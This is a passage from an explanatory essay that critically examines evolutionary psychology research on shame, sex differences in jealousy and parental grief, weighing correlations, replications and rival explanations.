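Sznycer and Tooby's team tested the central prediction with 29 short scenarios, such as neglecting one's children, being ungenerous, or having poor table manners. One group rated how negatively they would view a person of their own age and sex in each situation, from 1 to 7. A different group rated how much shame they would feel in each situation. Across the scenarios, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of .69 among 118 Americans, .79 among 155 Indians, and .67 among 165 Israelis, who rated only 24 of the scenarios.

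These correlations are across scenarios, so they mean that the situations one group judged most harshly tended to be those in which the other group expected the most shame. Nobody rated both, so the data can't connect a person's shame with that person's beliefs about what others think, or show that people who fear disapproval more feel more shame. Averaging also removes individual differences, and one person's shame may follow public opinion much less closely than a group's average does.

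Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, repeated the study with 81 students in Hawaii, after committing themselves in advance to a plan of analysis. The correlation was .73. These are four of the scenarios, with the average ratings:

| Scenario | How negatively others viewed it | Expected shame |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a neighbour's shop | 5.97 | 6.33 |
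| Not being generous | 5.03 | 5.40 |
| Having a face disfigured in an accident | 1.59 | 5.14 |
| Not knowing how to load or fire a gun | 1.51 | 1.93 |

Three of these fit the prediction well, but disfigurement does not. Students expected to feel nearly as much shame about a disfigured face as about being ungenerous, even though others hardly held it against anyone. A correlation of .73 leaves almost half of the variation between scenarios unexplained, so Sznycer overstates the fit when he says, in UC Santa Barbara's *The Universality of Shame*, that shame moves "in lockstep" with other people's values.

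Supporters could reply that people don't like to admit they would think less of someone with a disfigured face, but would still treat that person worse. That may be true, but then the rating would be a poor measure of devaluation, which is supposed to mean helping people less and harming them more.

The Israeli, Indian and American participants lived in large societies connected by mass media, so Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, applied the method to 899 people in 15 small communities. These included herders in Mongolia, fishers in Chile, and the Ik of Uganda, who hunt and garden. Participants responded to 12 scenarios, and most used a four-point scale because many could not read. Correlations between shame and local judgements ranged from .69 to .94, averaging .84. Shame in one community also correlated with judgements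 in other communities, at .69 on average. Communities that were closer together, or more alike in language or religion, did not agree more.

Each of these figures is rough because it is based on only 12 scenarios. A correlation of .84, for example, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about .51 to .95. The consistency across 15 places is more impressive than any single result, though what it proves about evolution is a separate question. The wording also made agreement more likely. Participants read "He is lazy" rather than "He fishes only once a week", and people who disagree about how much fishing is enough can still agree that laziness is bad. The 2016 study also included scenarios on which Americans and Indians disagreed. As the theory predicts, shame in those scenarios did not follow the foreign group's judgements.

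Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023), in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, found that shame and disapproval matched even among acts of roughly similar badness, not just across acts as different as theft and clumsiness. They placed 25 actions in three settings each. Yelling, for example, took place at a rock concert, on the metro or in a library. Among 76 Americans, the correlation between shame and disapproval was .57 within the 25 acceptable scenarios, .84 within the mildly disgraceful ones, and .88 within the most disgraceful. Among 62 Indians, it was .46, .69 and .77. The Indian results are harder to interpret because the raters there did not reliably agree about how bad the acts in the two milder sets were, so it is unclear what common standard shame was following.

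### Rating shame or rating badness

Leroux and colleagues concede that participants in both groups may have been rating how bad each act is, which would be a much simpler explanation of all these results. Someone rating their shame after reading "I am in the library yelling" may think "that's quite bad" and choose a 5. Someone else who reads that Steven is yelling in the library may think the same and also choose a 5. The correlation would then show only that people agree about which acts are bad.

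Cohen and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. Most students have never stolen from a neighbour's shop or had their face disfigured, so to judge how ashamed they would be, they may imagine how they would view someone else in that position, which is what the other group was asked to do.

Greater precision doesn't answer this objection, since people can agree about small differences in badness too. Another finding from 2016, that shame followed other people's judgements more closely than anxiety or sadness did, doesn't answer it either. In a second American sample, the correlations were .79 for shame, .37 for anxiety and .23 for sadness. People who were merely rating badness would probably produce the same pattern, because the word "shame", unlike "sadness", already suggests bad conduct.

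Disfigurement is also a problem for the simplest version of this reading, because the two groups should not have differed so much about it if they were rating the same thing. The students who rated shame may have been thinking about how terrible the accident would be for them, or about how strangers would stare.

Leroux and colleagues discuss a second alternative, in which the shame is real but follows people's own standards instead of other people's. This is close to the attributional theory, the main psychological rival to the information threat theory. It holds that people feel shame when they fall short of their own ideals and blame the failure on the kind of person they are. Someone who fails an exam feels shame if they blame low intelligence, and guilt if they blame not having studied. The surveys can't rule this out, because participants mostly shared the standards by which others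 judged them. A better test would use people who don't share those standards, such as an atheist who skips a religious service in a devout village.

### Shame without wrongdoing

Robertson and colleagues instead kept the act the same and changed what others thought of it. Their paper begins with an American sailor who, after police questioned him aggressively, confessed to a murder he could not have committed because he was on duty aboard his ship. He later said how ashamed he was. But he had come to feel responsible for the crime, so he may also have been ashamed because he believed he had violated his own standards.

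Their first experiment avoids this difficulty. American adults imagined waiting tables at a bar where the staff share tips, and swapping their own $50 bill for $50 in change from the tip box. In one version, nobody else is there. In another, two colleagues walk in during the swap and may or may not notice. In a third, the colleagues stare at the hand in the box. Participants expected to feel more shame the more likely their colleagues were to suspect theft, although the difference between the second and third versions could easily be due to chance (p = .09). The act is equally innocent in every version, so wrongdoing can't explain the increase.

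In the second experiment, fifty-seven undergraduate women got to know each other in real groups of four to six and then earned tokens at separate computers. They could keep their tokens or put them into a shared account, which grew by at least half and was then divided equally. Each token a woman contributed returned her less than one token, so she earned most by giving nothing. The women contributed 67 per cent of their tokens on average, and the researchers told each of them that everyone else had given everything.

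Half of the women, chosen at random, then read on the computer that nobody wanted to keep working with them, along with comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help." The rest read that everybody wanted them to stay. The excluded women reported about three-quarters of a point more shame on a five-point scale, whereas the share of tokens a woman had contributed made almost no difference to how much shame she reported (β = −0.03).

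This is evidence against the strong claim that shame has nothing to do with other people's opinions. It is weaker evidence that people feel shame while knowing they did nothing wrong. A woman who had contributed half of her tokens and believed the others had given all of theirs could reasonably accept the criticism. Her shame might then come from her own standards, and the others might only have drawn her attention to her failure to meet them.

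Only the women who gave everything could be sure that the complaint was false. Among them, the 13 who were excluded felt more ashamed than the 12 who were not, and the effect was about as large as in the whole group (r = .33 vs. .37). But with so few women, the difference could be chance (one-tailed p = .055). Even these women may have wondered whether they had been dull or unfriendly when the group first met. Tracy and Ibasco (2026) found that people feel more shame or guilt when they fall below expectations, and a woman who had given everything would hardly expect everyone to reject her.

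The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that other people's opinions can cause shame when the act stays the same. They don't show that shame is proportional to the loss of regard, because the second experiment compared only total rejection with total acceptance. The evidence for proportionality still comes from the surveys. Leroux and colleagues add that people feel more shame about accidentally harming a likeable employee than a tyrannical boss, presumably because others would judge them more harshly. But people may also themselves think it worse to hurt a likeable person.

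### When hiding pays

None of these studies examined whether hiding a wrong is a good strategy. Shen (2018) tested this with a computer model in *The evolution of shame and guilt*. Each member of a group plays 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with other members. In each round, a cooperator loses c to give the partner b. Ten strategies compete in pairs.

Three of the player types play tit-for-tat but sometimes cheat by mistake and remember whom they cheated. Guilty players cooperate with the victim the next time they meet, and don't hit back if the victim retaliates. Hiders avoid the victim from then on, while deniers keep cheating the victim.

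Hiders do well because they gain from their mistakes and are never punished for them. Suppose that b is 1, c is 0.25, and a hider cheats by mistake one time in ten. Against ordinary tit-for-tat players, the hider always receives 1 and gives up 0.25 nine times in ten, for an average of 0.775 per meeting. The tit-for-tat players receive 1 nine times in ten and always give up 0.25, for an average of 0.65. Across the settings Shen tried, hiders outcompeted the rival strategy more than half the time.

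Hiding is evolutionarily stable against the other nine strategies if hiders don't run out of people to cheat and any two members meet often enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. The first condition can fail in a group of 20, where someone who makes a mistake in a tenth of 200 meetings will make about 20 mistakes but has only 19 possible victims. If the second fails, players who always cheat will take over. With 200 meetings each, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.75, they take over in groups of 50 or more.

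Shen admits that the program favours hiders. When a hider meets a past victim, the program immediately supplies another partner, so hiders never miss a chance to cooperate. In real life, avoiding people usually means having fewer partners. The model also leaves out gossip, and this omission helps hiders even more. Victims never tell anyone who cheated them, so the hider's reputation with the rest of the group stays intact. According to the information threat theory, shame evolved because such news does spread.

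Shen also compared groups in which everyone used the same strategy. In groups of 10 or 20, guilty players earned the most. In groups of 100, hiders earned slightly more, which Shen attributes to their built-in advantage. Shen concludes that shame helps individuals within a group, while guilt helps groups compete with other groups.

This model and the surveys should not be treated as two confirmations of one theory. Shame in the model comes after the offence and never prevents one, because mistakes happen at a fixed rate. The surveys asked about anticipated shame, which is supposed to deter people. Every offence in the model is equally bad, so the model can't explain why shame should be greater for some acts than for others. The surveys included misfortunes such as poverty, where nobody has cheated anyone, and didn't ask whether people would hide. To test the theory's central prediction, a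 model would need offences that differ in seriousness and some chance that news of them spreads.

### Shame by other people's standards

Philosophers disagree about whether disapproval alone can make someone ashamed. Richard Wollheim thought that people can feel shame, unlike emotions such as pride, because of a standard they reject, which he called "an alien force assaulting the self". A woman may feel ashamed when colleagues sneer at her for being a woman, even though she thinks their attitude contemptible. Pride in a painting, however, makes sense only if the painter thinks it is good.

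In *Shame's Guilt Disproved*, Deonna and Teroni accept that this happens but don't think the sneer is enough to explain it, since the same sneer might just make her angry. They argue that she feels shame only if the sneer threatens something she herself values, such as belonging to the group, being in good standing with it, or being treated as a free person. She can value these things without sharing the standard by which her colleagues judge her.

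Critics point out that people feel shame when nobody is watching, for instance over being mean to a friend, and sometimes over acts that everybody else would praise. The information threat theory can explain some private shame as a warning about what would happen if others found out, but not when the person knows that others would approve. To explain those cases, supporters would have to say that shame sometimes misfires, or that people go on applying standards they learned from an earlier audience.

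The shame of the excluded women who gave everything fits both views. They presumably didn't think they had been selfish, but they may well have wanted the others to like them. Deonna and Teroni's list of values is so broad that almost any hurtful disapproval will threaten something on it, which makes their view hard to refute. Deonna and Teroni could also object that the experiment produced humiliation instead of shame, a distinction they think psychologists neglect.

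The two views make different predictions when someone depends on people whose regard means nothing to them. Suppose the atheist in the devout village despises the neighbours and stays only because no one else for miles has a well. According to the information threat theory, the neighbours' contempt should still cause shame, because they can make the atheist's life much worse. Deonna and Teroni would expect fear or anger instead, unless the contempt also threatened something the atheist valued. The exclusion experiment can't show which view is right, because the researchers had the women get to know each other first so that the group would matter to them.

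## Jealousy and the charge of just-so stories

Suppose the lender of the coat finds out that the acquaintance has been seeing the lender's partner. Unlike shame, which protects a person's standing with everyone who might hear about an offence, jealousy protects a relationship with one person against a rival. Some affairs may threaten that relationship more than others, so the lender may find it worse to learn that the two had slept together than that they had fallen in love, or the reverse.

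Men and women tend to answer the question differently. In *Sex Differences in Jealousy*, Buss, Larsen and colleagues (1992) proposed an evolutionary reason, building on earlier work by Donald Symons, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. A woman knows that a child she bears is hers, but an ancestral man could not be sure that his partner's child was his. If she slept with someone else, he might spend years providing for another man's child. An ancestral woman risked losing her partner's time, food and protection to another woman and her children, and his falling in love with someone else would have been an early warning. Both kinds of infidelity should therefore upset both sexes, but men should react more than women to sexual infidelity, and women more than men to emotional infidelity.

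Critics often dismiss explanations like this as just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump. They complain that someone could tell an equally neat story if the facts were the opposite.

### Unequal costs, but no game

The hypothesis uses very little game theory. Buss and colleagues compare how much each kind of affair would have harmed an ancestral man and an ancestral woman, and infer that each sex became more sensitive to the kind that harmed it more. They don't describe competing strategies or derive an equilibrium.

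A game-theoretic model of jealousy would have to include how other people respond. Suppose that a man who guards his partner loses 1 unit through lost time and quarrels, but prevents an affair that would lose him 10. Guarding is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an affair without it is above one in ten. But if nearly all men guard their partners, few rivals will look for affairs. The chance may then fall below one in ten, and a relaxed man does better. If few men guard, rivals have more to gain, and guarding becomes worthwhile again. As in the hawk-dove game, the population could settle into a mixture of jealous and relaxed men. Women's choices would matter too, since a woman may leave a man who constantly watches her, and a woman who is committed to her partner by love needs less watching.

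The philosopher Neven Sesardic defends the hypothesis in *Evolution of Human Jealousy* (2003), but concedes that someone would still have to model whether the gain in paternity outweighed the conflicts, injuries and deaths that jealousy can cause. Without such a model, the argument predicts the direction of a sex difference but not its size. It also doesn't predict what share of men should be more upset by sexual infidelity than by emotional infidelity, which later became a major point of dispute.

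### Sex or love?

Buss and colleagues asked 202 American students which would upset them more, a partner having passionate sex with someone else or forming a deep emotional attachment to that person. Sixty per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women said the sex would. In a second sample of 309 students, the figures were 49 and 19 per cent. Among men in this sample, 55 per cent of those who had been in a committed sexual relationship chose sex, compared with 29 per cent of those who had not. Such experience made little difference to women's answers.

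The researchers also measured the bodily reactions of 55 students who imagined both kinds of affair. Men's pulses rose by 4.8 beats a minute when they imagined the sex and by 3.0 when they imagined the love. Women's rose by 2.3 and 2.6, a difference that could easily be chance. Electrical activity in the skin, another sign of arousal, fitted the prediction in both sexes. But Buss and colleagues acknowledged that men may simply react strongly to any thought of sex. In a later experiment by the psychologist Christine Harris, men who imagined sex with their own partner were just as aroused as men who imagined their partner having sex with someone else.

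The difference in answers has held up much better. Harris (2003), in *A Review of Sex Differences in Sexual Jealousy*, combined 32 samples and found that the odds of choosing sex were about 2.7 times as high for men as for women. Among heterosexuals, the ratio was about 3.3 in student samples and 2.0 in older ones. The philosopher David Buller collected results from several countries in *Evolutionary psychology: the emperor's new paradigm* (2005). These are the percentages who said that the sex would be worse:

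| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| United States (1992 study) | 60 | 17 |
| South Korea | 59 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 51 | 31 |
| Japan | 38 | 13 |
| Germany | 28 | 16 |
| China | 21 | 5 |
| Average, including five more American samples | 51 | 22 |

In every country studied, more men than women chose sexual infidelity as more upsetting than emotional infidelity, which is impressive. But Chinese men chose it about as rarely as the American women in the 1992 study. Harris calculated that American and Chinese men differ more from each other than men and women do overall. An inherited capacity could respond to local conditions, but supporters of this explanation would need to say in advance which conditions matter.

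In *Investigating the emergence of sex differences in jealousy responses*, Larsen, Bendixen and colleagues (2021) looked for the age at which the difference appears. They gave two such dilemmas to 1,266 heterosexual Norwegian pupils aged 16 to 19. Boys' odds of choosing the sexual option were 2.65 times those of girls in one dilemma and 2.78 times in the other. They had expected the gap to widen with age and with sexual and romantic experience, but none of these clearly affected it.

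The difference was already there at age 16, when few ancestral males would have had a long-term partner to guard. Larsen and colleagues suggest that jealousy may develop early to prepare boys for later life. That is possible, but they proposed it only after their predictions had failed.

### When people rate each affair separately

A forced-choice question shows whether sexual or emotional infidelity would upset a person more, but not by how much. Suppose every man would rate his distress at 5.1 out of 6 for sexual infidelity and 5.0 for emotional infidelity, and every woman would give the reverse ratings. All the men and none of the women would choose sexual infidelity as more upsetting, even though both sexes would feel almost the same.

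Rating scales can hide differences. Someone who finds both sexual and emotional infidelity unbearable may give each the top rating of 6, even if one would clearly be worse. Harris rejects this as a general explanation because in several studies both men and women rated sexual infidelity as more upsetting than emotional infidelity, which would not happen if everyone gave both the top rating.

Kato (2014), in *Testing the sexual imagination hypothesis for gender differences in response to infidelity*, had 2,241 Japanese students rate both affairs from 1 to 6. Of these students, 598 were in a committed relationship and 1,643 were not. Their average ratings were:

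| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In a relationship: sexual infidelity | 4.68 | 4.67 |
| In a relationship: emotional infidelity | 4.63 | 4.79 |
| Not in a relationship: sexual infidelity | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Not in a relationship: emotional infidelity | 4.40 | 4.68 |

Students who were not in a relationship showed the predicted sex difference, but among those who were, men and women reacted almost identically to sexual infidelity. Kato proposes that men generally imagine sex more vividly, and that being in a relationship helps women imagine a partner's affair just as clearly. If the evolutionary hypothesis were right, the sex difference should be at least as large among people who have a partner to lose.

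The result is less conclusive than Kato suggests. He reports a 96 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one he found among students in relationships, but that can't be right, because the difference was only 0.01 points and the sample was far too small to detect it reliably. The confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 points, so the true difference could be nearly as large as the 0.24 points among the other students. Even so, the overall pattern differed significantly between the two groups.

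*Relationship status and gender-related differences in response to infidelity* (Kato and Okubo, 2023) supports Kato's earlier finding with both a forced choice and rating scales, given to 1,572 Japanese students. In the forced choice, 48 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women who had ever been in a committed relationship said sexual infidelity was worse. Among those who had not, 35 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women did. Neither theory explains why experience was associated with a larger change in women's answers than in men's here, but mattered only for men in the 1992 study and hardly mattered for either sex in Norway.

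Kato and Okubo also report that about 69 per cent of earlier studies using forced choice supported the evolutionary hypothesis, while about two-thirds of those using ratings gave reasons to doubt it. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as support. Suppose men rate sexual and emotional infidelity both at 5, while women rate sexual infidelity at 4.5 and emotional infidelity at 5. The psychologist Brad Sagarin would accept this as support, because men react more strongly to sexual infidelity, relative to emotional infidelity, than women do. Harris would also want men to rate sexual infidelity above emotional infidelity and women to do the opposite.

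Answers to forced-choice questions may also depend on deliberate reasoning. The New York Times reported an experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues in which some participants had to remember numbers while they chose. In this group, both women and men said that sexual infidelity would be worse. Buss replied that he could think of any number of situations in which the sex difference would disappear. That may be true, but distraction alone should have made the women's answers more random, not led most of them to pick sexual infidelity as worse.

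### Attractive rivals and same-sex affairs

The evolutionary hypothesis also predicts which rivals provoke jealousy. If men look for signs of fertility in a partner and women look for a good provider, women should be more jealous of attractive rivals and men of dominant ones. A Dutch study of 152 students found this pattern in 1998. Pollet and Saxton (2020), in *Jealousy as a Function of Rival Characteristics*, repeated the study with 339 people and then with 456. Participants imagined their partner flirting at a party with a stranger, whose photograph was attractive or unattractive and whose description suggested a leader or a follower.

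The first replication found the predicted difference for attractiveness but not for dominance, and the second found neither. Pollet and Saxton then combined their results with those of earlier studies. They found that a rival's looks affected women's jealousy somewhat more than men's (r = .22, from 5,899 people), but they found no sign that a rival's dominance affected men's more than women's (r = .01, from 4,038 people). The results for attractiveness varied widely between studies, and the difference could also arise because women learn from experience that men notice looks.

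These results suggest that *The evolution of jealousy* (Buss and Haselton, 2005) was too confident in reporting that all 13 of the predicted sex differences it listed had been confirmed. One prediction was that men are especially distressed by rivals with more resources. Dominance is not the same as wealth, but the 1998 prediction was based on the idea that dominance is a sign that a man can provide for a family.

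Other studies varied the risk to paternity. A man whose wife has an affair with a woman has no reason to fear raising a rival's child. *A Reproductive Threat-Based Model of Evolved Sex Differences in Jealousy* (Sagarin, Becker and colleagues, 2012) reports that the usual sex difference disappears when heterosexual people consider a partner's same-sex affair, and also among gay men and lesbians. The evolutionary hypothesis predicts both findings.

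Kennair, Bendixen and Schmitt (2025), in *Male Sex, Masculinization, Sexual Orientation, and Gynephilia Synergistically Predict Increased Sexual Jealousy*, gave 4,465 Norwegians four dilemmas about whether sexual or emotional infidelity would be worse. Heterosexual men chose sexual infidelity in half of the dilemmas on average, and heterosexual women in 27 per cent (d = 0.63). There was no clear sex difference among bisexual people or between gay men and lesbians. The result for bisexual men is harder to explain than the result for gay men, because bisexual men with female partners face the same risk as heterosexual men of raising another man's child.

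Contrary to the researchers' prediction, bisexual men who lived with a woman chose sexual infidelity less often than heterosexual men who did (d = 0.54). The result is uncertain because this bisexual group had only 31 men and another team found no such difference. Kennair and colleagues nevertheless call the result a challenge for an evolutionary approach.

They also measured how masculine people were in their childhood play, job preferences, thinking style and view of themselves. More masculine men were more upset by sexual infidelity, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly the men were attracted to women rather than men. Sexual jealousy was markedly higher only among men with a strong and nearly exclusive attraction to women. It isn't clear why selection would have tied a defence against uncertain paternity to exclusive attraction, when any man who helped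 raise a woman's children would have benefited from that defence.

### What people might learn instead

DeSteno and Salovey (1996), in *Evolutionary Origins of Sex Differences in Jealousy?*, offered a rival explanation of the forced-choice results, arguing that men and women have different beliefs about what an affair means. If a man thinks that women rarely have sex without love, a partner's sexual affair suggests to him that she also loves someone else. If a woman thinks that men often have sex without love but rarely love without having sex, a partner's emotional affair suggests to her that he is also sleeping with someone else.

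The two dilemmas in the Norwegian school study help to test this. In one, pupils chose between sex without emotional attachment and attachment without sex. In the other, they were told that both had happened and chose which aspect was worse. Pupils didn't have to guess in either case whether one kind of infidelity implied the other, yet the sex difference was large in both. Beliefs about double losses therefore can't be the whole explanation.

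Buller's version is harder to rule out. He argues that people learn how likely an affair is to end a relationship. Research has linked affairs to unhappiness with a partner much more strongly in women than in men, so a man may have more reason than a woman to see a sexual affair as a sign that his partner will leave. He might still draw this conclusion if the affair involved no emotional attachment, though it would be less obvious. Buller adds that Dutch and German men rarely choose sex as worse because their cultures are more relaxed about affairs. This fits the German figures, but Dutch men matched the average for all samples on the question in the table. They chose sex unusually rarely only on a second question, which compared trying different sexual positions with falling in love.

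Harris favours a broader social-cognitive theory. As Pollet and Saxton describe it, people evolved a flexible capacity for jealousy, which they feel when a rival threatens their view of themselves or the rewards they get from a relationship. What they find threatening depends on what they have learned to value. This theory can easily explain differences between countries, but it too risks becoming a just-so story, because almost any pattern could be attributed to what people in a given place value.

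In 1992, Buss and colleagues made the more specific prediction that men's sexual jealousy and women's jealousy over commitment would both be greater in cultures where men invest heavily in children. Scelza and colleagues tested this prediction in 2020 in societies including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia. According to Larsen and colleagues, jealousy was more severe where parents invested more and extramarital sex was rarer. Kennair and colleagues add that men were more distressed by sexual infidelity where fathers invested heavily.

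This result supports a prediction made almost thirty years earlier. But it does not clearly favour inherited sex differences over learning, because people who depend more on each other also have more to lose from an affair, and can know it. Kennair and colleagues reply that no individual could learn how much unknowingly raising another man's child reduces his own reproduction, so only selection could have produced a response to it. However, men hear about such cases from others, and can learn from laws and gossip to fear something that has never happened to them.

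Violence is poor evidence for a sex difference in jealousy unless researchers account for men's greater violence in general. Buss and colleagues cited Daly and Wilson's finding that male sexual jealousy is the leading cause of wife-beating and spousal murder. But men commit more murders of most kinds, so they could commit most jealous murders even if jealousy were no stronger a motive for men than for women. When Harris accounted for the difference in overall murder rates, she found no evidence that jealousy disproportionately drives men to kill.

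### Sesardic's requirements and Buller's verdict

The philosopher Paul Griffiths made a careful version of the just-so charge. Evolutionary psychologists had explained men's attraction to young women by the number of children such women could still have. Griffiths replied that if men had preferred somewhat older women, that preference could just as easily have been explained by the women's skills and proven fertility. Sesardic thinks this alternative explanation fails, because a partner's skills hardly matter in a brief affair and an older woman has fewer fertile years left for a long marriage. He proposes that an explanation is more than a just-so story if it follows from a well-confirmed theory, makes successful predictions, and explains results that its rivals can't.

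Sesardic draws support from Trivers's well-confirmed theory of parental investment. Males provide no care for the young in more than 95 per cent of mammal species, and where they do, selection should favour males who direct it to their own offspring. In over 90 per cent of bird species both parents care for the young, and studies of swallows, dunnocks and other birds show males guarding their mates. Male house mice usually kill any newborn they find, but start caring for newborns about three weeks after mating, when the young could be theirs.

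These examples make it plausible that men evolved some way of protecting their paternity, but they support the particular sex difference in jealousy less strongly. Mice protect paternity without guarding a mate, and a man could guard his partner out of a general fear of losing her. The theory also doesn't settle whether guarding did humans more good than harm, a question Sesardic admits nobody had modelled.

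Sesardic supports the theory's predictions with the 1992 results, their replication in several countries, and a survey that found violent male sexual jealousy in all but seven of 139 societies. Daly and Wilson later argued that the seven exceptions were mistaken. The survey shows that male jealousy is widespread, but it is not evidence that men and women respond to different things. Since Sesardic wrote, the evidence has become more mixed. The sex difference in forced choices has appeared repeatedly, but predictions about teenagers' experience, dominant rivals and bisexual men have not been well supported.

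The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Sesardic considers only the double-loss explanation in detail, and he is right that it failed the tests evolutionary psychologists set for it. He also complains that it doesn't explain why men and women would have different beliefs about affairs, but Buller's point about unhappy relationships suggests a reason.

Buller rejects the hypothesis because, in his view, it implies that men should mind sexual infidelity more than emotional infidelity. Only 51 per cent of men did so on the first question, and on the second 62 per cent found emotional infidelity worse. Kennair and colleagues call this a common misreading, because the hypothesis only predicts that more men than women will find sexual infidelity worse. The 1992 paper supports them, since it says that both kinds of infidelity should distress both sexes and that men and women should weigh them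 differently. But this defence makes the prediction easier to satisfy. Any theory that gives men an extra reason to worry about sex predicts the same difference, so finding it again does little to show which theory is right.

Sesardic concludes that a theory can be methodologically sound and still be wrong, and the failed predictions are good evidence that this one is testable. In a Scientific American interview, *Psyching Out Evolutionary Psychology*, Buller welcomed the search for an evolutionary explanation of jealousy but criticised the assumption that if jealousy is an adaptation, men and women must have separate mental mechanisms for it. They might instead have inherited the same tendency to guard a valuable relationship, and learned from those around them which affairs are most likely to end it.

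## Parental grief and the difference between a cause and a motive

Jealousy can protect a relationship that still exists, but nothing parents feel after a child's death will bring the child back. For months, their grief may leave them hardly able to work or look after their other children. *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief* calls grief especially puzzling because natural selection should weed out reactions that leave people less able to deal with the problems they face.

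Many people also dislike the idea that grief has an evolutionary explanation. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief*, Nesse (2005) concedes that calling grief a useful trait seems "preposterous and somewhat cold-blooded". The best-known study of the subject can sound even colder, because it compares parents' grief with the number of grandchildren they might have had.

### A child's reproductive value

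In 1989 the psychologists Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang tested whether grief for a child depends on the child's reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children that a person of a given age can still expect to have. In a population of constant size, the reproductive value at age x is

v(x) = Σ [l(y)/l(x)] × m(y),

summed over every age y from x onwards. Here l(y)/l(x) is the chance that someone aged x survives to age y, and m(y) is the average number of children people have at that age.

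Reproductive value rises during childhood because a newborn may die before having any children, while a fifteen-year-old has already survived the most dangerous years. It falls in adulthood as people have fewer fertile years left. Suppose that in one society half of all newborns reach 15 and those who do have four children on average. In another, 99 per cent reach 15 and have two. The values might then look like this:

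| Age | Many children die | Few children die |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 2.0 | 1.98 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.99 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Where many children die, the value doubles between birth and 15. Where few do, it barely changes before adulthood.

Crawford and his colleagues asked Canadian adults to imagine that two sons, or two daughters, of different ages had died in a car accident, and to say which death would cause a parent more grief. (Accounts of the study give either 436 or 221 raters.) The children were one day old or 1, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 20, 30 or 50 years old. The researchers then used Thurstone scaling to turn these choices into a grief score for each age. If raters split evenly between two ages, the scores are equal. If 69 per cent choose one age, its score is half a unit higher, and if 84 per cent do, it is a full unit higher.

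The grief scores correlated .64 with reproductive value in British Columbia and .92 with reproductive value among the !Kung, a people of southern Africa who lived by hunting and gathering. The researchers had also predicted that the link would be stronger among raters with less reproductive value of their own, who had fewer children still to come, but it wasn't.

### An elegant experiment?

Yudkowsky's *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* (2009) praises the study, relying on a summary in Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal*. Yudkowsky was impressed by the size of the second correlation and by a prediction that nobody would have thought to test without evolutionary theory. He also thought the study showed very cleanly that an emotion can have an evolutionary cause without having reproduction as its motive. If parents were calculating a child's reproductive value, even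 subconsciously, their grief should have followed the Canadian figures, but it followed figures from a way of life that Canadians had never known.

The prediction deserves some credit, since it isn't obvious that people would expect more grief for a child of ten than for a baby. But the correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky cites the 221 raters as a reason for confidence, and having many raters does make the average scores more reliable, but the correlation is calculated across only ten ages. With ten independent observations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of .92 runs from .69 to .98, and for .64 it runs from .02 to .90. But neighbouring ages aren't independent, because grief and reproductive value both change gradually.

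Any two curves that rise and then fall are likely to be highly correlated. For example, two imaginary curves might both start at half their maximum at birth, rise in a straight line to a peak, and fall in a straight line to zero at 50. If one peaks at 13 and the other at 20, their correlation at the ten ages in the study is .93. Without the 50-year-olds, it drops to .80. A correlation of .92 therefore can't show that grief peaks at the age the theory predicts. In Wright's summary, grief peaks just before adolescence, whereas Nesse puts the peak at about the age when people start having children.

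The raters may instead have thought that parents have barely got to know a newborn, and that a child of 50 has already had most of a life. These two thoughts would produce a curve that rises and then falls, with no reference to reproduction. The twin study *Psychobiological and evolutionary perspectives on coping and health characteristics following loss* mentions that grief in the 1989 study was more closely correlated with reproductive value than with the child's age. But age only goes up, so it could never match a curve that rises and falls. A fairer comparison would have been with a measure of how close parents usually feel to children of each age.

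The scaling method also can't distinguish a slight preference that nearly everyone has from a strong one, a weakness it shares with the forced choices about infidelity.

The contrast between Canada and the !Kung is the most interesting part of the result, but it isn't evidence for hunter-gatherers in particular, because farming societies with high child mortality would also have a curve that rises steeply before adulthood. Yudkowsky wondered whether the !Kung were typical of ancestral hunter-gatherers. Comparing the scores with several hunter-gatherer and farming populations would show how much the choice of the !Kung mattered.

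### What bereaved parents report

The raters were estimating other people's grief. Yudkowsky argues that imagined grief may be the better measure, because the thought of losing a child makes parents careful, while grief after a death comes too late to save that child. This is a good reply to the complaint that the children were imaginary. It works less well for this study, which asked adults in general about "a parent" and did not ask parents how much they dreaded losing their own child.

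Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a child dies*, collected ratings of grief from 263 bereaved parents. Mothers grieved more than fathers, and parents grieved more for healthy children than for unhealthy ones. According to the twin study, parents also reported more grief for children who they thought took after their own side of the family. An evolutionary theory can explain all three findings, but each has other possible explanations. Mothers may grieve more because they usually spend more time with children. Parents of a very sick child may have started grieving before the death, or may feel some relief that the child is no longer in pain. And parents who miss a child terribly may come to see a stronger likeness.

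White and Fessler (2013), in *Evolutionizing grief*, cite several studies in which the loss of an adolescent child was among the most painful losses. These support the idea that parents grieve more for older children than for babies. Nesse asks whether grief might peak at this age because parents feel especially close to adolescents. He doubts it, because teenagers are often surly and distant and their parents grieve no less for them. But parents can be very attached to a teenager who is surly and distant.

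The parent's age might matter as well as the child's. *An evolutionary approach to grief-related rumination* (2021) surveyed 619 people who had sought help for grief. The results suggest that as people get older, they spend less time going over the causes of their own children's deaths and more time going over the causes of young relatives' deaths. The researchers take this as support for evolutionary theory. But the opposite result could also have fit the theory, since an older parent is less able to have another child and so has more to lose.

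### Three explanations of grief

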